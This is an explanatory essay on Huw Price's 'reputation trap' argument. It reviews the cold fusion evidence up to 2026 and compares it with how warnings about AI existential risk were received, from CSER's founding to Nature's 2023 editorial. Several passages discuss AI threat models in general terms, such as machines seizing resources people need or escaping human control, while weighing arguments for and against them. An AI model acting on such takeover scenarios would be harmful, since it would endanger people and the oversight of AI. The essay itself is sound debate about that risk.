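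The split does show that informed outsiders could disagree about the evidence, which counts against dismissing cold fusion as obvious nonsense. The panel's openness to good proposals supports Price more strongly, because it bears directly on whether to investigate. The proposals it had in mind would test whether palladium loaded with deuterium produces unexplained energy, and whether deuterium nuclei fuse at energies of about an electronvolt, which is typical of chemistry.

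### Rossi, Brillouin and the bets

Price had hoped that events would soon make such arguments unnecessary. The year-long trial of Andrea Rossi's one-megawatt plant ended in spring 2016, and its official validator reported many times more heat than the energy put in. Industrial Heat, Tom Darden's company, did not believe the report and refused to pay an $89 million success fee that Rossi said it owed him. Rossi sued, then withdrew the case in 2017 as part of a settlement. Price thought the evidence from the case "did not inspire great confidence" in the reactor, and neither did a demonstration he attended in Stockholm that November. By 2019 he saw evidence of dishonesty in Rossi's dealings with Industrial Heat, though he still thought Rossi might have something.

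Besides his dinner bet, Price had by then made bets at long odds with several critics, with the proceeds going to research on existential risk. He would win if, after three years, Rossi or Robert Godes of Brillouin Energy had produced evidence that made it more than 50% likely that their technology generated substantial excess heat. Three judges would settle any disagreement.

In March 2019 Price conceded that Rossi had not managed it, but thought it "greatly more likely than not" that the company Brillouin had what it claimed. Francis Tanzella, a researcher at SRI International, had tested Brillouin's reactors and reported excess heat that grew from a few milliwatts in 2016 to several watts in early 2018. The company itself had since claimed about 50 watts, with roughly twice as much power coming out as going in.

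The judges, all physicists, decided the bet against Price in mid-2019. Losing at long odds is not very embarrassing, but by then Price expected to win, so the result counts against his reading of the evidence. It counts less against his case for investigation, because someone can consistently put the probability of a claim between 5% and 50%, and because Price reports that the judges were more open than some of his opponents to the idea that the field deserved serious attention.

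### Google's null result

*Cold fusion* (2019), from the organisation building the ITER reactor, covered Google's null result, published the same year, under the line "End of story?". Google's researchers thought the question was not quite settled, because they had been unable to create the conditions in which the effect supposedly occurs.

How much the programme's failure should change anyone's mind depends on s, the chance that it would have detected a real effect. Someone who initially gave cold fusion a 5% probability should drop to about 2.6% if s was 50%, but only to 4.5% if s was 10%. Defenders of cold fusion can reasonably choose the lower value of s, but they then have to accept that the programme was a weaker investment than it looked, and that another like it would be too.

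Google's teams did detect fusion in a different experiment, in which a plasma of deuterium ions surrounded a negatively charged palladium wire. Physicists already knew that ions striking a metal at high speed can fuse with deuterium inside it, and had first produced such fusion in 1934. Fleischmann and Pons made the much stranger claim that nuclei fused in a metal that nobody was bombarding.

### Fusion driven by beams

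The best-known recent results also come from bombardment. Curtis Berlinguette, a chemist at the University of British Columbia who had led one of the Google teams, published an experiment in *Nature* in August 2025. His group fired deuterium ions into one side of a palladium target while an electrochemical cell pushed more deuterium in from the other. The university's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025) compares one volt in the cell to 800 atmospheres of pressure. The extra deuterium gave the incoming ions more to hit, and the fusion rate rose by 15%, with an uncertainty of 2 percentage points according to the preprint, *Electrochemically-enhanced nuclear fusion of deuterium*.

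The group counted neutrons and did not measure heat, so the experiment does not test the claim of excess heat. It is also not a step towards a power source. Nature Asia gives the output as about a billionth of a watt for every 15 watts of input, and Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) describes a new source of energy as unlikely.

Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues, with ARPA-E funding, reported a more surprising result in *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime* (2025). They placed a thin palladium or titanium foil between an electrochemical cell and a vacuum chamber. The cell loaded the foil with deuterium while a beam of deuterium ions struck the other side. They lowered the collision energy from 6,500 electronvolts to 250 and counted the protons and neutrons that fusion emits.

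The fusion rate should fall exponentially as the ions slow down. Electrons in a metal partly shield the nuclei from each other, which makes the fall less steep. The results fitted this picture down to 2,500 electronvolts, with stronger shielding in palladium than in titanium and more shielding when the cell was running. Below that energy, the rate stopped falling. At 250 electronvolts it was more than 10<sup>18</sup> times the rate expected for bare nuclei, and with the cell running it was nearly a billion times higher than shielding could explain. Karahadian and colleagues suggest that shielding may vary with depth in the foil, or that an unknown nuclear resonance may be raising the rate.

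If other laboratories confirm the plateau, metals affect fusion far more than standard theory allows. That would weaken the theoretical objection to cold fusion, but not by 18 powers of ten, because the slowest ions still had about ten thousand times the thermal energy of an atom at room temperature. When the team switched off the beam and left the electrochemical cell running, the condition closest to the Utah experiment, the proton signal fell to the background level and there was no sign of fusion. Karahadian and colleagues report no excess heat and put the fusion rates many orders of magnitude below what a power source would need.

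Messinger and colleagues cite this paper as a sign that ARPA-E achieved its aim of getting convincing radiation measurements. But the agency had defined LENR as a process that releases nuclear energies from an input of chemical energies, about one electronvolt per atom. Even the weakest beam had hundreds of times that energy.

Berkeley Lab, where the team ran its beam experiments, now offers a related technology that replaces the beam with alpha particles from a radioactive source (Berkeley Lab 2026). The laboratory describes it as a cheap radiation source that users can switch on and off. It still depends on fast particles but needs no accelerator.

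### Clean Planet

The Japanese company Clean Planet claims excess heat. Hideki Yoshino, who had made his money in English-language schools, founded it in 2012 after the Fukushima disaster, and it works with Tohoku University. The company says it had a 100-watt device in 2018 and began testing one-kilowatt prototypes in 2021. That year the boiler manufacturer Miura agreed to develop industrial boilers with Clean Planet. The Japanese business press expected a prototype in 2022 and sales in 2023.

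In 2022 Price asked readers to consider the company's published timeline and divide their confidence among three explanations: the claims were true, they were honest but serious mistakes, or someone was being deceptive. He thought deception vanishingly unlikely and gave honest error a probability of less than 20%, which left at least 80% for the claims being true.

The timeline alone can't justify that figure. A company that was honestly mismeasuring its heat would publish much the same timeline as one measuring it correctly, so the timeline barely helps distinguish the first two explanations. Price's confidence had to come from earlier work in the field, and he had just misjudged Brillouin on similar grounds.

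Clean Planet has since attracted more money and support. In 2024, Yasuhiro Iwamura, who leads the research at Tohoku, and his colleagues published a paper reporting heat from layered metals and hydrogen gas that they said known chemistry could not explain. In 2025 the Tokyo government awarded the company one billion yen, about $6.8 million. The precious metals group Tanaka invested in August 2026. Renewable Energy Magazine's *Tanaka invests in Clean Planet to accelerate innovation in next-generation energy* (2026) described the technology as still in development and mentioned no product. Messinger and colleagues think the company is doing very well, but acknowledge that no one, including Clean Planet, has released a working prototype reactor. The lack of a prototype should have lowered an estimate of 80%, though it does not show that the heat is an error, because new energy technologies are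 often late.

### The verdicts of 2026

Messinger, Metzler and Price end their 2026 paper by criticizing the scientists and editors who dismissed cold fusion. They are nearly certain that the dismissal was reckless given the stakes. They think it highly probable that it discarded some interesting new science, and they see a significant probability, which they find hard to estimate, that it discarded an important technology.

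Jonah Messinger and Florian Metzler have an interest in the answer. They worked in ARPA-E's programme as part of an MIT team and received some funding from the Anthropocene Institute, whose president, Carl Page, was an investor in Brillouin when Price wrote about him in 2022. The paper declares the team membership and the funding, and states that its authors have no relevant financial interests.

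The first charge does not depend on whether cold fusion is real, just as a driver can be reckless without hitting anyone. It fits *Nature*'s call for mockery well, but less so the 1989 panel, which supported further experiments.

The beam experiments have made the second charge more plausible, but they concern how metals affect nuclei that a beam is already driving together, whereas the claim physicists rejected in 1989 was that an electrode produced heat without being bombarded. Research on that claim might have led to the beam results sooner, as it eventually did at Google, and the delay would be a real loss even if Fleischmann and Pons were wrong. The third charge still rests on reports of excess heat, which nobody has yet produced on demand in a way that persuades independent physicists.

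## How concern about AI risk was received

Price was thinking about AI before he took up cold fusion. In the summer of 2011 he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer, who thought himself as likely to die in an AI accident as from cancer or heart disease. The Facebook joke about Rossi came later that year. In *Calling Attention to Elephants*, Price (2024) recalls that he already had catastrophic risks on his mind and was struck by the parallels.

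The 2015 essay names "emerging extreme risks" as an area where wrongly dismissing a claim could be disastrous, but it does not mention AI. Price had been talking about AI's poor reputation since 2012, but he did not compare it with cold fusion at any length until *Calling Attention to Elephants*. Even there, he uses the term "reputation trap" only for cold fusion.

### Lending Cambridge's name

The fear that machines might surpass humans dates back at least to the early 1950s, when Alan Turing discussed it. In 1965 I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, predicted an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve themselves until they leave humans far behind.

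In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, published in the New York Times, Price (2013) gave his own reasons for concern. Humans dominate other species because of their intelligence, which evolved under tight constraints, such as a brain that has to fit through the birth canal. Machines without those constraints might one day control the environment far better than people do. They would not need to be hostile or able to write philosophy to be dangerous. An automated furniture factory would be dangerous if it worked out how to seize resources that people need to survive. Price had seen no strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi, but he saw "no compelling grounds for confidence" that humanity would come through in reasonable shape, and he thought that was enough to justify concern. His argument shows that the danger is possible but gives little idea of how probable it is.

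Few academics were thinking about the question. In August 2011 Tallinn gave his warning at a physics conference in Copenhagen, and a physicist who heard it blogged about it the next day in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). The physicist wished for "something intelligent to tell him" but knew little about the subject. Price then arranged for the Cambridge Centre for Science and Policy to invite Tallinn to give a public lecture in February 2012. Some of the centre's staff worried that the topic was too "way out" for their distinguished lecture series.

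That spring, Price told Martin Rees that people regarded some of the issues the two wanted to study as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said the project mattered for that reason, since serious risks might be going unexamined. They decided that their new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) should use the standing of Cambridge and of their supporters to make neglected risks respectable to study. Price says the centre was also meant to help find out which of these risks people could safely ignore.

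In the University of Cambridge's 2012 announcement, Price called it "an additional danger" if the risks of AI stayed outside serious investigation for sociological reasons. This was the main idea of the reputation trap, applied to AI three years before the Aeon essay. He told the Associated Press that people tended to see AI risk as "a flakey concern" (Hui, 2012, *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*). Gizmodo covered the story and was "anxious to see" whether anyone would take Price and his colleagues seriously.

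This is much milder than what happened to cold fusion researchers. Tallinn got his invitation, and a famous university put its name to the project within a year. Price does not describe anyone losing a job or having a paper refused because of AI risk. Some insiders who raised concerns were also well respected. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's classic textbook, warning on his website that unconstrained success in AI would bring huge risks and huge benefits. AI risk was stigmatised, but there is little evidence that it was ever in a full reputation trap.

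In 2015 the Templeton World Charity Foundation gave CSER a grant to study extreme technological risks, and one of the five subprojects dealt with reputation in science. That subproject led to a workshop at Trinity College in 2017. The organisers asked whether science could protect useful "fringe-dwellers" from its own immune system. They invited several researchers they called mavericks, who spoke about their experience working on AI risk, nanotechnology risk, geoengineering and cold fusion.

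AI risk was by then the most respectable of the four. In *We need the best of human intelligence*, Price (2016) welcomed an open letter, signed by many thousands of AI researchers and others, that called for safe and beneficial AI. When an American think tank gave a mock "Luddite award" to a group of AI sceptics including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, *Nature* published an editorial defending their "legitimate concerns", according to BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?*.

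### Nature's editorial of 2023

*Nature* took a different position in June 2023. The success of ChatGPT had made AI a political issue. In March, prominent researchers had publicly called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in May they had signed a public statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority.

The warnings drew strong criticism. Two Oxford professors, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), described them as science fiction "dressed up as science". *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and that pandemics, nuclear war and climate change were more pressing. It added that if AI executives really thought their current systems or the next ones might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres. That is a fair test of anyone who thinks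 the danger is immediate, but someone who expects it in twenty years can consistently keep the data centres running and start preparing now.

*Nature*'s editors told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises their reasons. The editors argued that talk of doomsday diverts attention from the harm AI is already doing. They also argued that it encourages nations to race to develop AI, which makes a catastrophic war with AI weapons more likely. In their view, it serves technology companies too, because the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. Finally, they said it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate and exclude other points of view.

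Price and Matthew Connelly, a historian who was then CSER's director, first replied in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). They thought it absurd to assume that people could not worry about two things at once. They also pointed to connections between present and future risks. For example, if addictive algorithms are damaging people's mental health, societies will be less able to deal with every other threat. That October, *Nature* published a letter from them criticizing its position, *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well*.

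Price (2023) developed the argument alone in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. Because wrongly dismissing an existential risk would do so much harm, he placed the burden of proof on those who want to set it aside, much as a criminal court places it on the prosecution. He granted that leading AI researchers were on both sides, but thought the sceptics had to meet a much higher standard. He argued that *Nature*'s editors, who had dismissed the worries of Russell and others as "fearmongering narratives", could not possibly have had the expertise to meet it.

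His main historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the rubber seals in the booster rockets, had predicted a catastrophe six months earlier. On the eve of the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours that it was too dangerous to fly. Their managers at first agreed, then overruled them after a NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. When the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed NASA's engineers for the official inquiry, they put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches.

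The example shows how badly managers can misjudge a risk when they don't want to hear about it. But as Price acknowledges, the Thiokol engineers had designed the part they were worried about, and they were warning about a launch the next day. The AI researchers were warning about machines nobody had built yet.

Price then asked what level of risk would be acceptable for AI that threatened the whole species. He compared it with commercial aviation, where about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year mean a risk of roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. He offered this figure as "a very crude upper bound".

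A 1 in 10 million chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 800 expected deaths, so the figure is hardly overcautious. However, it isn't clear what the AI equivalent of a flight would be. If each new AI system carried this risk, a thousand systems would together carry a risk of about 1 in 10,000. Airlines also know their accident rate from experience, whereas nobody has comparable data on human extinction. Even if the risk from AI were below 1 in 10 million, nobody could show that it was.

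Price's criticism of the editors only partly answers them. Most of their reasons concerned the effects of talking about doomsday, and someone could accept those reasons and still think the danger is real. But they also contrasted existential risks with "actual risks", which implies that existential risks are not real. Price was right to ask what this claim about probability was based on.

Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction had increased investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022 to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the funding and the fear. They also noted that academics, politicians and campaigners signed the May statement, as well as executives. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the March letter, but their reasoning can be checked without trusting them. It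 shows that the editors' claim is unproven, though the claim may still be partly true, since it is hard to measure what people would otherwise have focused on.

Price accepts that the two groups of researchers face at least some competition for time and money, but he thinks this is a reason for them to work together. Two AI safety researchers, Brauner and Chan, likewise argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing present problems could help prevent extinction. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch was still unconvinced in September 2025. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that they took long-term risks seriously but thought extreme predictions were hindering effective regulation.

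### How far the comparison with cold fusion holds

In *Calling Attention to Elephants*, Price ranks four neglected ideas that he has championed. He is more confident that AI risk deserves study than that cold fusion does, and he considers AI's possible impact greater. AI risk also has a stronger claim to attention because a mistake about it could lead to extinction, which nobody could reverse. By contrast, if scientists were wrong to dismiss cold fusion in 1989, they can still develop it later, after losing some decades of clean energy.

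AI risk is harder to test than cold fusion, however. Researchers can load palladium with deuterium and measure the heat, and decades of unreliable results have counted against cold fusion. The gravest warnings about AI concern systems more powerful than any that exist, so good behaviour by today's systems does little to refute them. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested that evidence might arrive before a disaster. If AI improves gradually, any fundamental problem of control should cause smaller failures first.

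Mistaken fears about AI could also do harm. Price could say of cold fusion that a false positive wastes only some time and money, and the same is true of a research centre on AI risk. But a long halt to AI development would also delay any medicines or sources of energy that AI might help to discover. Price's starving sailors, who pass an island without noticing it, are as relevant here as his icebergs. Tallinn compares precautions against AI to wearing a seat belt, which makes sense even if an accident is unlikely. A long halt would be more like giving up driving, which might be a much greater sacrifice.

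The low bar for studying a risk therefore doesn't apply to regulating it. Price mostly argues for study, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* ends by recommending only that people concerned with short-term and long-term risks work together. His aviation figure goes further because it concerns how much risk to accept. A government that enforced it would have to stop advanced AI development until somebody proved the technology safe to a standard that nobody can measure. Governments deciding on regulation must estimate both the danger and the cost of the restrictions, and "big bang, low bar" provides neither estimate.

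Some people accept the principle for AI but reject its application to cold fusion. Several of the critics Price bet against had links to the Silicon Valley rationalist community, where worry about AI was common long before it was respectable. Price offered to introduce them to his cold fusion contacts nearby, including the researcher who had tested Brillouin's reactors, but they were not interested, which he thought showed a lack of humility. They may have thought cold fusion too improbable to justify a meeting. That would be consistent with taking AI risk seriously, but their refusal to look into cold fusion made their estimate harder to defend.

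A stigmatised group may also criticise itself too little, as Goodstein saw among cold fusion researchers. By 2020 the case for AI risk had already moved millions of dollars and changed many people's careers, yet Garfinkel thought hardly anyone had examined it closely. He had several objections to the classic arguments:

- They relied on vague concepts such as "optimisation power" and on simplified thought experiments.
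- They often assumed that a single system would suddenly leap far ahead of all others.
- They treated human preferences as too subtle to specify, although machine learning already produces subtle behaviour, such as recognising faces, that nobody can specify exactly.
- They inferred that AI would probably be dangerous because most possible goals would make it so. Garfinkel replied that most possible aeroplanes have at least one window open, but engineers do not choose designs at random.

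He also said that very few sceptical experts had written down, point by point, where they thought the arguments failed. Swoboda and colleagues found in 2025 that critics of AI risk were still making their case mainly in interviews and opinion pieces. Stigma may be part of the reason, because a scholar who thinks a subject silly has little incentive to write a careful rebuttal.

Even so, AI risk researchers seem to have been more open to criticism than cold fusion researchers were. Garfinkel worked in the field himself, and the interview appeared on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which had been urging people to pursue careers in AI safety. His conclusion also supports Price's distinction between investigating a claim and believing it. He thought the published arguments were weak, but still considered AI safety one of the best things to work on, because the danger was plausible and few people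 were studying it.

### How far the stigma has lifted

Governments made AI safety a focus of international conferences in 2023 and 2024, then moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit. Brookings, an American think tank, approved of the shift for the time being because resources were limited, but also urged policymakers to understand the threat.

Prominent people in the industry have voiced concern publicly since 2023, when technology executives signed the May statement on extinction. Executives are more like Thiokol's managers than its engineers, but in this case some of them gave the warning. The March letter also counts against the *Nature* editors' fear that such warnings would weaken the case for regulation, because its signatories asked governments to impose a moratorium if the AI laboratories did not quickly agree to a pause.

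Many people still do not accept the concern. In 2025 Brookings found policymakers inclined to dismiss it as overblown and speculative. Their doubts can delay legislation, but the subject is not in a reputation trap, because leading scientists and company executives will discuss it under their own names.

Price thinks the causes of this change would be hard to disentangle, and claims only that Cambridge's work "may have played some part", especially early on. Cambridge went further in its submission to the REF, the national assessment of British university research, crediting CSER with helping to shape the field and with changing international norms for publishing AI research. Universities write these submissions to show their influence, so Price's cautious account is the better guide.

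The timing suggests that prestigious backing was not enough to make political leaders take the concern seriously. CSER had Cambridge's name behind it from 2012, and thousands of people had signed an open letter by 2016, but heads of government took up existential risk only in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown the public what AI could do. New evidence of danger played some part. In 2022, for instance, researchers showed that an AI system built to design medicines could generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. But that was evidence that people might misuse AI, not that AI would escape human control.

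Progress in AI itself probably mattered most. It undermined the most common reason for ignoring the question, that such machines belonged to science fiction, though it did not prove that advanced AI would be uncontrollable. It also helped bring more respected people into the debate. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most eminent researchers, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Google's name similarly gave cold fusion more credibility, but cold fusion still has no device that makes it harder to dismiss, as ChatGPT did for AI.
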